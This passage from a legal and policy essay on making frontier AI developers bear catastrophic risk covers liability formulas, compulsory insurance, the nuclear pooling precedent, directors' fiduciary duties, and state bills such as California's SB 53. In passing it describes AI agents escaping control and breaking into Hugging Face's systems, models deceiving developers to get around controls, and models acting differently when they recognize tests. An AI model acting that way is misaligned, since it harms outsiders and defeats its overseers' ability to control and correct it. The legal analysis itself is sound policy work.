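A better protection in the formula is that reducing ordinary accidents does not reduce the expected punitive damages unless N falls too. If the developer of the clinical trial system halves its ordinary accidents, it saves $20 million in compensation but still expects to pay $200 million in punitive damages. If it eliminates them, it saves $240 million, even though the risk of catastrophe has not changed. Most of the reward for suppressing warnings therefore comes only from suppressing all of them, which is also the hardest thing to do.

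Trout (2024) raises other objections in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. Injuries that reliably accompany the larger danger might be hard to find, and juries would improvise their estimates, which would vary widely. Developers would also learn little from the awards about what to fix, so a developer might decide that good lawyers were a safer investment than better precautions.

Weil replies that juries can make mistakes as long as they are not biased in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect. But estimates of catastrophe differ by factors of ten, and such errors do not cancel out. If half of juries set N ten times too high and half set it ten times too low, the average award is about five times too large. Weil's better reply is that regulators have a harder job, because a jury needs only to estimate the danger, while regulators must also know which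 precautions would reduce it.

An economic model by Chen and colleagues supports part of Weil's approach. In the model, making developers pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can improve welfare. But when developers can direct research specifically at extreme risks, liability cannot produce the best result, and regulating those risks can do better.

### Insurance that rises with capability

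According to the Berkman Klein Center, Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with minimums that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. For example, a legislature might require $100 million of coverage for an ordinary chatbot and $10 billion for a model that can break into well-defended networks.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows how requiring insurance could help. Someone with $100,000 who faces a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm has an expected liability of only $1,000, because they can't lose more than they have. If they must buy $500,000 of cover, they pay a premium of about $5,000 instead. If the insurer can see how careful they are, a precaution that lowers the risk from 1% to 0.9% cuts the premium by $500, five times the $100 it would save them without insurance.

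The $5 billion developer would respond in the same way. If it needed $10 billion of cover and its insurer charged a fair price for each safety regime, it would choose the advanced regime. It would choose the comprehensive one only if the cover exceeded $32.5 billion, putting more than $37.5 billion at stake once its own $5 billion is included. The typical mistake in this area is a bill that makes developers liable for catastrophes without saying who will pay. The mistake is evident when supporters quote the possible damages as if a developer could lose that much.

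Insurance can also weaken the incentive to take precautions. If the premium stays the same whatever a fully insured developer does, the developer saves $10 million by dropping even the basic regime. Shavell observes that insurers can check equipment more easily than behavior. An insurer could have confirmed that OpenAI had a monitoring tool, but would have found it harder to predict that the staff on call would let the test continue after the tool raised an alarm. Requiring insurance can also exclude a small company or university that cannot afford the premium, even if its work is worth the risk.

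In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for a company that underwrites AI risk, favors a narrow insurance requirement covering catastrophes at a few major developers, preferably through a mutual insurer that they own together. Trout concludes that a broad requirement with low limits would be the wrong design. The narrow requirement would forbid a developer to insure itself through its own subsidiary, since the developer would still bear the loss. Developers can also shift losses to customers by contract, but the Future of Life Institute's model bill would void any contract that forces a customer to cover a frontier developer's liability.

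### What insurers cover now

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) divides AI risks into those that policies expressly cover, those they exclude, and "silent" risks that they neither mention nor exclude. Insurers prefer losses that are accidental, limited, and possible to estimate. The loss from a chatbot giving one customer bad advice fits these criteria reasonably well, but losses from a flaw in a frontier model used by thousands of companies do not, because all the companies might claim at once.

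Some insurers have begun to cover AI losses, while others are moving to exclude them. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold cover for AI performance since 2018, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering policies for losses from malfunctioning AI tools. But Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Several insurers have sought or written broader exclusions.

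The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. If the $5 billion developer could lose another $300 million, its choice of regime would not change. Insurers might offer more if a law created steady demand, but $10 billion for a single developer would be a very large increase, and $32.5 billion is probably more than the private market could provide.

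### Pooling and the nuclear precedent

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them cannot pay. The proposal is modeled on the American system in which insurers cover the obligations of a failed competitor.

Sharing liability would give competitors a reason to make the $5 billion developer safer, but it would not directly change the choice of the developer itself, which would still lose only $5 billion. If competitors had to pay the next $60 billion in damages, moving the developer from the advanced to the comprehensive regime would save them $240 million on average and cost only $150 million. They would have reason to pay for the move themselves, or to refuse to work with the developer until it improved. A careful company might fairly object to paying for a reckless rival's harm, and competitors would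 need some access to one another's safety records, which could raise antitrust problems.

American nuclear power already works partly this way. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a reactor's operator must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the reactors contribute. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts this second layer of coverage at about $13 billion. In 2023, the regulator raised the maximum contribution to about $158 million per reactor to adjust for inflation, which brings the total closer to $15 billion.

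The law caps the industry's liability at the first two layers. If an accident exceeds them, it commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public. That is less definite than *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests when it describes the government as the third layer. Europe's Paris Convention system is more explicit about what governments contribute. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the participating countries together.

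Insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the largest American claim, and no accident has ever drawn on the second layer. A severe accident could exceed both layers many times over. In 2016 Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster, including cleanup and dismantling the plant, at 21.5 trillion yen, then almost $190 billion.

It is harder to establish whether nuclear insurers made reactors safer. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the first layer of coverage, sends specialized engineers to inspect plants and make recommendations to operators. A mutual insurer that covers other losses requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects plants. In one case, after a utility ignored its warnings, the institute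 took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

This shows that private inspectors can have power, but it is weak evidence that insurance was the cause. The industry founded the institute after Three Mile Island, when it also faced stricter regulation and feared that another accident would turn the public against every plant. Weil thinks American nuclear safety depends mostly on detailed rules. The government's fees for covering operators did little for safety, since they depended on a plant's maximum power output and not on how carefully the operator ran it.

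AI would be harder to insure than nuclear power. Reactors change slowly and inspectors can visit them, while a developer may release several models in a year. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* also predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident. It is easier to identify a radiation leak than to establish whether an AI agent contributed to a power failure.

### The state as last insurer

Governments usually end up paying for disasters that private insurers cannot cover, so they have reason to charge for the risk in advance. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes a compulsory federal program in which a developer pays a fee before each large training run. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risk in a regular survey. Each respondent would also predict the others' answers, and would earn more for giving an answer that proved more common than the group had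 predicted. In theory, this rewards honesty if respondents expect most of the others to be honest. A developer's answers would not count toward its own fee, so that it isn't tempted to understate its own risk.

A fee works even for extinction, because the government collects it before any harm occurs. Suppose the $5 billion developer pays a fee equal to the expected harm beyond what it could cover itself. The fee would be $1.95 billion under the basic regime and $195 million under the comprehensive one, so the developer would choose the comprehensive regime. If the experts and the developer thought every risk was ten times smaller, the developer would choose the advanced regime, as the Hand formula requires on those figures.

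The survey can get experts to answer more honestly, but it can't make their estimates more accurate, and nobody can check estimates of extinction risk against experience. Still, applying one estimate, made before training, to every developer would give more consistent results than separate jury verdicts after accidents. Trout also recommends that the fee rise with the computing power used in training. This would repeat the mistake of charging nuclear plants by their power output unless the fee also fell when a developer took better precautions.

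## Applying fiduciary duties to AI companies

Directors decide whether a company releases a risky model or pays for another round of tests, but they owe their duties of loyalty and care to the company and its shareholders, not to everyone the model might harm.

A shareholder who thinks directors have broken their duties usually sues on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, shareholders sued Boeing's directors and settled for $237.5 million. The directors' insurers paid that money to Boeing, and the victims' families received none of it.

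Fiduciary duties therefore cover a danger to the public only to the extent that it also endangers the company. At the $5 billion developer facing a $200 billion catastrophe, directors who cared only about shareholders would count $5 billion of the harm, or one-fortieth.

In English law, the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to consider the community and the environment as they promote the company's success, but the community cannot sue them for failing to. In 2023 the High Court refused to let ClientEarth, an environmental group with 27 shares in Shell, sue Shell's directors over their climate strategy, largely because it considered directors better placed than judges to weigh climate risks against a company's other concerns.

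### Bad decisions and missing oversight

The business judgment rule protects cautious directors as well as bold ones. Under the rule, American courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. In 1968 an Illinois court refused to let a shareholder challenge the Chicago Cubs for playing no night games at home, though every other major-league baseball team played them. The team's president thought night games would harm the neighborhood, and the court accepted that the neighborhood could matter to the company in the long run.

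Directors have to inform themselves before making a decision. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without reading the agreement. The next year, Delaware's legislature let companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness, and most large companies have done so. A shareholder seeking damages now usually has to prove disloyalty or bad faith.

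The duty most relevant to AI safety comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors must try to set up a system that brings them the information they need. Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court made this duty part of the duty of loyalty, so the exemption for carelessness doesn't cover it. A plaintiff must prove that the directors made no attempt to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and deliberately ignored its warnings. In either case, the plaintiff must also prove that the directors knew they were neglecting their duties. The Caremark judge called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

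### Ice cream and airplanes

Plaintiffs' chances improved with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream killed three people. The company recalled all its products, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workers. The Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's oversight claim go ahead. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was "mission critical", yet the board had no committee responsible for it, did not discuss it regularly and did not require managers to pass on warnings. Managers had received several positive listeria tests, but none appeared in the board's minutes.

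The directors pointed out that Blue Bell had to follow food safety regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The court found this insufficient because the board had made no effort of its own to monitor food safety.

In 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company cases, applied the same reasoning to Boeing. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that managers' reports dealt mostly with production and costs. They also alleged that the board treated the first crash as a public relations problem and did not look into the plane's safety. The judge let the claim against the directors proceed, but the case settled before any court decided whether they had acted in bad faith.

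### When directors expect a catastrophe

A board that believes its product could be catastrophic can hardly treat safety as a side issue. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic warned investors of "existential risks to humanity" in its registration statement. The company could not easily argue that AI safety matters less to its business than listeria did to the ice cream maker in *Marchand*. The case therefore supports board-level monitoring of safety at any frontier developer.

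Fiduciary law gives much less support for requiring monitoring to keep growing with the believed risk. A tenfold increase in risk can justify several more precautions under the Hand formula, but *Marchand* requires only that a board make a good-faith effort to monitor safety. A board that reviews safety every quarter has made that effort, and a court is unlikely to ask whether it should have met monthly.

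Directors' beliefs also matter more in fiduciary law than in negligence. Menlove's confidence in his haystack was no defense, but a director who sincerely thinks AI cannot do serious harm has not knowingly neglected anything. A judge might still infer bad faith if the danger was obvious and the board had no system at all for monitoring it. Ramakrishnan describes how liability discourages developers from looking for dangers, but a board with no way of learning about them also risks liability, which partly offsets this problem.

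The case closest to frontier AI involved SolarWinds, a software company. In 2020, hackers hid malicious code in one of its updates, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Shareholders sued the directors, alleging that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2022. The judge accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the company, but the directors had assigned it to two committees, and poor oversight was not bad faith. He also noted that nobody had accused the company of breaking a law. Delaware courts have mostly applied the Caremark duty to lawbreaking and have hesitated to extend it to ordinary business risks.

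OpenAI's directors would have a similar defense over the July incident if they had a working system for reporting safety problems, since on-call staff let the test continue after the June alert. Their defense would be weaker if they had known about the at least 80 losses of control that California cites and asked for no changes.

Legislation can strengthen this duty indirectly. Delaware directors may not knowingly let their company break the law, even when breaking it is profitable. California and New York laws that require safety protocols therefore give boards something specific to monitor, which makes a frontier developer's position more like Blue Bell's than SolarWinds's.

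### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor interviewed by Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to show how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Musk offered so much that, in Gadinis's view, Twitter's directors would have broken their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a benefit corporation could have taken that concern into account.

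Becoming a public benefit corporation gives directors more freedom but gives the public no right to sue. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can enforce the directors' duty to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of others. Those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. For a company worth $1 trillion, listing its shares lowers the threshold from $20 billion to $2 million. Even then, the directors will win if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that some sensible person would have approved. Anthropic concedes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders".

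A broad mission doesn't necessarily favor caution either. A director who expects AI to cure cancer could argue that benefiting humanity requires an earlier release, while a colleague who fears a catastrophe could cite the same mission to argue for delay. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell whom Ortutay also interviewed, worries that people immersed in Silicon Valley may not ask the right questions about what counts as a public benefit.

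People often mistake a company's mission for a promise that the public can enforce. For example, they quote the words "benefit of humanity" from a charter but cannot name anyone who could sue over them.

### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation

Both companies have added another body to keep the board to the company's mission. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees' special shares let them elect a growing number of directors. By October 2026 they could elect four of the seven directors, as loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

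When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, the trust lost sole control of the deciding seat on the board. Ortutay reports that the trust now elects three directors. Ordinary shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes for those seats through a special share. The trust nominates the seventh director, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must consent to that director's appointment or removal. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust's directors as a majority of the board, which is true only if they include the seventh.

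The trust can therefore stop the founders from filling the board with their own choices, but it cannot replace a majority of directors without the founders' cooperation. According to loops, the chief executive could break tied votes before the company went public. If that rule still applies, an empty seventh seat would favor management. Gadinis adds that the trustees cannot direct the board's everyday decisions. If they object to a release, they have to go to the effort of removing directors.

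OpenAI's history shows that a board's legal power to dismiss its chief executive can have little effect if employees threaten to leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". As Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

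In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized its business as a benefit corporation under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, agreed not to oppose the change in return for several commitments. When deciding safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's safety committee can require precautions and halt a release, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

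The safety rule goes further than the ordinary duty of a benefit corporation because it doesn't allow profit to be weighed at all. Its main weakness is that the foundation and the company started with almost the same directors, so on most questions the directors would be supervising themselves. The power to halt a release also wouldn't have stopped the July test, though the committee could have demanded better isolation. OpenAI made its promises to the two attorneys general, so members of the public could not sue if it broke them.

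### *Musk v. OpenAI*

The largest attempt to enforce an AI company's mission in court failed because it was filed too late. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it about $38 million. In 2024 he sued, arguing that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which is property the recipient may use only for a particular charitable purpose. He argued that OpenAI had broken this trust by becoming a profit-seeking business. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers indicated she would be inclined to block OpenAI's restructuring if such a trust existed.

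OpenAI argued that a donor could not sue. The judge disagreed in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, holding that a donor who gives money for a specific purpose can enforce that purpose alongside the attorney general. She left for trial the question of whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts. He claimed he had given on the condition that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source.

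The evidence included private notes by Greg Brockman, another founder. In November 2017, after assuring Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, Brockman wrote that if it became a for-profit company three months later "then it was a lie". But the jurors never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. After a three-week trial in May 2026, they stopped at the first question on the verdict form, finding that Musk had sued too late (*Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, Daily Journal, 2026). The judge agreed and dismissed the claims (Fortune, 2026).

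The verdict leaves open whether OpenAI's mission was legally binding. The January order is useful to donors, but it is one trial judge's ruling and gives no rights to users or the public. The time limit could defeat many similar claims, because a company usually drifts from its mission gradually. Musk said he discovered the full extent of the change only in 2023, while OpenAI pointed out that it had sent him the terms of its for-profit arm in 2018. A win for Musk might not have made OpenAI's models safer. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that he wanted Altman off the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. But a nonprofit that published its most capable models could be more dangerous than a company that kept them private.

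### Safety teams and auditors under the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before those standards are set.

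Nobody can sue a company just for breaking a voluntary commitment, but the accord could affect directors' duties by changing what the directors know. Shareholders can bring a Caremark claim against directors who deliberately ignore an auditor's warning.

The audits will help only if the findings reach the board. At Blue Bell, managers had test results that did not reach the directors. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress required the audit committees of listed companies to hire and supervise the financial auditors themselves, because auditors who depended on managers for work had been reluctant to challenge them. AI companies could adopt the same arrangement for safety auditors without waiting for a law. They could also let the head of the safety team speak to directors without the chief executive present.

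### Duties to users

Yale law professor Jack Balkin proposed a duty owed to users instead of shareholders. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), he compared online companies to doctors and lawyers, whose clients have to reveal sensitive information to get help, cannot easily check how it is used, and so need the law to forbid its use against them. The comparison suits chatbots well. A teenager who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts is trusting it much as a patient trusts a therapist, and a duty of loyalty would forbid the developer from using that information to keep the teenager online.

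Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company like Facebook cannot be loyal to users when its directors owe loyalty to shareholders who profit from exploiting users' data. A doctor's income, by contrast, does not normally depend on working against patients. They also feared that the fiduciary label would make dominant companies look trustworthy and draw attention away from breaking them up.

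Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must pursue profit within the law. If the law required loyalty to users, directors would have to make the company comply, just as they must obey pollution laws that cost shareholders money. He is right that the duties to users and shareholders would not legally conflict, since Delaware directors may not choose profitable lawbreaking. Khan and Pozen still have a practical point, because a vague duty is hard to enforce against a company that profits from each breach. Choi raises a related doubt about what loyalty would require of AI developers, which might mean collecting less data, testing more thoroughly or tailoring safety features to each user.

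For the largest risks, the main problem is that most victims would not be users. Hugging Face, for example, had not entrusted anything to the agents that broke into its systems. Loyalty to a user could also endanger others if the user were planning an attack. The law already addresses that conflict for therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and he later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who learns of such a danger must take reasonable care to protect the victim.

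In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2017), Balkin also argued that businesses using algorithms have a duty to strangers not to push the harms onto the public, and he compared doing so to a nuisance. That duty would grow with the harm a model could do, but it is much closer to tort law than to a duty of loyalty. California's public nuisance claim against OpenAI already relies on a similar idea.

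### Professional duties for engineers

*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Chinmayi Sharma, 2025) proposes placing duties on the engineers who build the models. They would need a license to build commercial AI products, and their profession would write technical standards and discipline its members. Sharma wants to move control over design from companies to engineers whose duty to the public comes before their employer's profits.

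Choi is less committed to licensing but suggests judging AI engineers as courts judge doctors, by the established customs of their profession. A practitioner who follows a respectable minority school of thought meets that standard. Choi thinks this suits a field whose methods are still changing, and that it would make experts explain under oath what their customs are. It could also help victims whose losses are purely financial, because the usual bar on such claims does not apply to professional malpractice. Engineers would probably need malpractice insurance, which insurers did not offer them when Choi was writing in 2024.

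Customary care is a poor standard for catastrophic risks. Experts disagree so widely about AI that an engineer who thinks the danger is trivial could find a school of thought that agrees. The duty would then depend on what the engineer's school believes, and the court rejected a similar standard in Menlove's case. Choi answers that some practices are unacceptable on any view, and a profession could start by listing them. Letting an agent keep running after an unexplained escape would be a good candidate.

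Licensing also gives engineers a reason to refuse a dangerous order, because they could lose their license for following it. But a licensed engineer may still give in to pressure from an employer. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold. Their vice president of engineering agreed with them, but changed his recommendation after a senior colleague told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Licensing would probably protect the public better if the law also barred companies from releasing an AI system without a licensed engineer's signature, and if that engineer could take an objection straight to the board.

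### A board that releases despite a 1% warning

Suppose the safety team at an AI company worth $4 billion tells the board that a new model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of losses to outsiders in its first year. Three more weeks of work would cost the company $30 million and cut the chance to 0.4%. Users would lose little by waiting because competitors sell similar models. The directors approve the release without discussing the risk or the delay.

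The delay would have prevented $60 million of expected harm at a cost of $30 million, so the Hand formula required it. It would have saved the company only $24 million in expected losses, leaving shareholders with an expected net loss of $6 million. Directors of an ordinary company could still have chosen to delay, since a court would accept that a reputation for safety is worth $6 million. Directors of a benefit corporation would have had to weigh the whole $60 million. Directors bound by OpenAI's commitments could have counted the $30 million as a reason to release sooner only to the extent that losing it would hurt the mission.

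The directors' worst mistake was not asking questions, because a 1% risk is too vague to act on until the board knows what the figure covers and what would reduce the risk.

| What the directors should have asked | What the minutes should record |
|---|---|
| What counts as severe harm, and over what period is the chance 1%? | The safety team's own wording, not a manager's summary |
| Which tests produced the figure, and who disagrees with it? | The range of estimates and any dissent |
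| What would each precaution cost, and how much would it lower the risk? | The options considered and the reason for rejecting each |
| Has anyone outside the company checked the work? | What the outsider saw and concluded |
| What would make the company withdraw the model? | The trigger, who can act on it and the date of the next report |

If the harm happens, the victims can sue the company for negligence and use the team's report as evidence, but they cannot sue the directors for breach of fiduciary duty. They might sue a director personally in tort for taking part in the careless decision, though that claim is harder to win.

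Shareholders could sue the directors on the company's behalf. Before suing, they can inspect board minutes and related papers under Delaware law if they have a proper reason. In the Blue Bell case, the minutes didn't mention the contamination, and the court inferred that the board had not discussed it. Here the minutes would show that a warning reached the board and that nobody asked about it. That looks careless, but the company has probably exempted its directors from damages for carelessness, and one poor discussion is weak evidence of bad faith. The shareholders' case would be much stronger if the release broke a safety law, or if the model set off alarms in its first month and the directors ignored those too.

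If the directors had asked every question in the table and still released the model, the business judgment rule would almost certainly protect them from shareholder lawsuits, but it would not protect the company from lawsuits by people the model harmed. Those plaintiffs' lawyers could show the jury that the board had knowingly rejected a precaution worth twice its cost.

In a benefit corporation, shareholders with enough stock could also claim that the board had failed to weigh the public's interests, and could sue before any harm occurred. But they would need to learn of the warning in time, and boards usually keep such reports confidential. If the model turns out to be harmless, no one will have a loss to recover, even though the directors took the same 1% risk.

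## Writing a duty that scales with risk into a statute

After hearing evidence about an accident, a judge can decide how much care the danger required. A legislature has to write its rule in advance for every developer, so it needs a measurable substitute for the danger. Bills on frontier AI mostly use the computing power that went into a model, the developer's revenue, the model's performance on tests, or the harm that has already occurred.

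### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes close to endorsing a duty that grows with risk. According to its findings, public safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Findings explain why a legislature passed a law. They impose no duties, though judges may use them to interpret an unclear provision.

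The binding provisions contain no general duty of care. They apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Every company that has trained such a model must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If the company had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it judges whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what precautions it will take. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

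This law may not have required OpenAI to report the July incident. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that can count even without an injury, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

SB 53 also lets each company choose its own precautions, so what the law requires depends largely on what the company believes. A developer that thinks catastrophe very unlikely can write a modest framework and comply with it. But breaking a published framework violates the statute, unlike breaking an internal rule, as in *Gilson*, and California courts can presume carelessness when the violation causes the kind of injury the statute aims to prevent. This helps victims, but it also gives developers a reason to write weaker rules,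 a problem *Gilson* avoided.

No section of SB 53 makes it a violation for a developer to take too little care. People who misread the law typically quote its findings as if they set the standard of care.

### SB 1047, the RAISE Act and SB 315

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, did contain such a section, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to keep their models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous and that focusing on the largest ones could create a false sense of security.

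That objection was fair against the threshold but weaker against the duty of care. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the duty.

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or doing $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of the 15 days SB 53 allows. The act takes effect in January 2027.

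The Illinois legislature had passed a third bill of this kind, SB 315, by early June 2026. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* that the bill's main distinguishing feature is a requirement for independent audits. He puts the maximum penalties under the three states' measures at between $1 million and $3 million. Penalties of that size would not persuade a developer to adopt even the basic safety regime in Ramakrishnan's example, which costs $10 million. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, or up to $30 million for a violation that lasts a month. These penalties grow with the length of the violation but not with how much harm the developer risks.

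### Choosing a stand-in for the size of the risk

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is the most common choice. It is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the model's weights and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 1 trillion parameters that learns from 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just above California's line. A developer knows this figure before training begins, and models that took more compute have generally been more capable.

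A developer can stay under SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations by training a smaller model on a larger model's answers, which gives the smaller model many of the larger one's abilities with much less compute. It can also let a model spend longer on each answer, since SB 53 counts the compute used to train a model but not to run it. Compute thresholds also become outdated quickly. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model two years later with an eighth of the compute, or 1.25 × 10^25 operations.

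The EU's AI Act deals with some of these problems. *Catastrophic Liability* describes its use of both compute and capability assessments. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, but the developer may argue that its model does not. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities.

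Revenue mainly shows whether a company can afford audits and paperwork. It is a poor measure of danger because a company can train a dangerous model before it has sold anything. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* cites Safe Superintelligence, the startup of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which could escape a revenue threshold meant for large developers. A legislature could close this gap by also covering companies that spend at least a certain amount on training. Inflation also gradually pushes smaller companies over any fixed dollar threshold.

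Tested capability is the measure closest to the risk. A statute could, for example, require stronger isolation for any model that can break into well-defended networks, whatever it cost to train. But a developer could use easy tests or make little effort to bring out a model's most dangerous abilities, and some models behave differently when they recognize a test. Tests also become outdated as models master them. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that nobody can yet say how much testing is enough to call a system safe. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, similarly criticizes a federal plan from OpenAI for relying on evaluation methods that researchers have not yet developed. A sensible statute would name the dangerous abilities and let an agency update the tests for these abilities.

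A threshold based on harm that has already occurred requires no forecast, and a court can usually count deaths more reliably than it can estimate probabilities. A company may still dispute whether its model caused them. If the threshold applied to each event separately, the company could also escape the rule when a single flaw caused 20 deaths a month for a year. Inflation would also erode a fixed dollar threshold. At 3% a year, $1 billion will be worth about $744 million in today's money after ten years. More seriously, the rule applies only after someone has suffered the harm, so it can prevent a disaster only by making developers worry about paying for it.

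Each stand-in for risk suits a different decision. Compute can determine which developers must test their models, because it is known early. Test results can determine which precautions a model needs, and actual harm can determine damages. Revenue is useful for deciding how much a small company should have to report.

### Proposals to make developers pay

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks favor relying on existing liability law, although it is unclear whether the developer or the business using an agent would have to pay. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when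 an agent acts on its own. Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes for a human and that "no one could be liable under current law". That warning is too pessimistic about physical injuries but fair for many purely financial losses.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a bill that would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the bill includes criminal as well as civil liability. Four other proposals cover a wider range of harm.

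| Proposal | Trigger | Standard of fault | Who is covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm (ARCH) Act | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, over $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Strict liability | Developers that have used over 10^26 operations in a training run and have a model capable of such harm | Model bill for states, July 2026 |
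| AI LEAD Act | Harm from a defective AI system, with no minimum | Mostly unreasonable design or warnings, with some strict liability | Developers of any AI system, and sometimes businesses that use it | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
| CLAIM Act | Harm caused by a developer's AI agents | Liability even with reasonable care | AI developers | House discussion draft, October 2026 |
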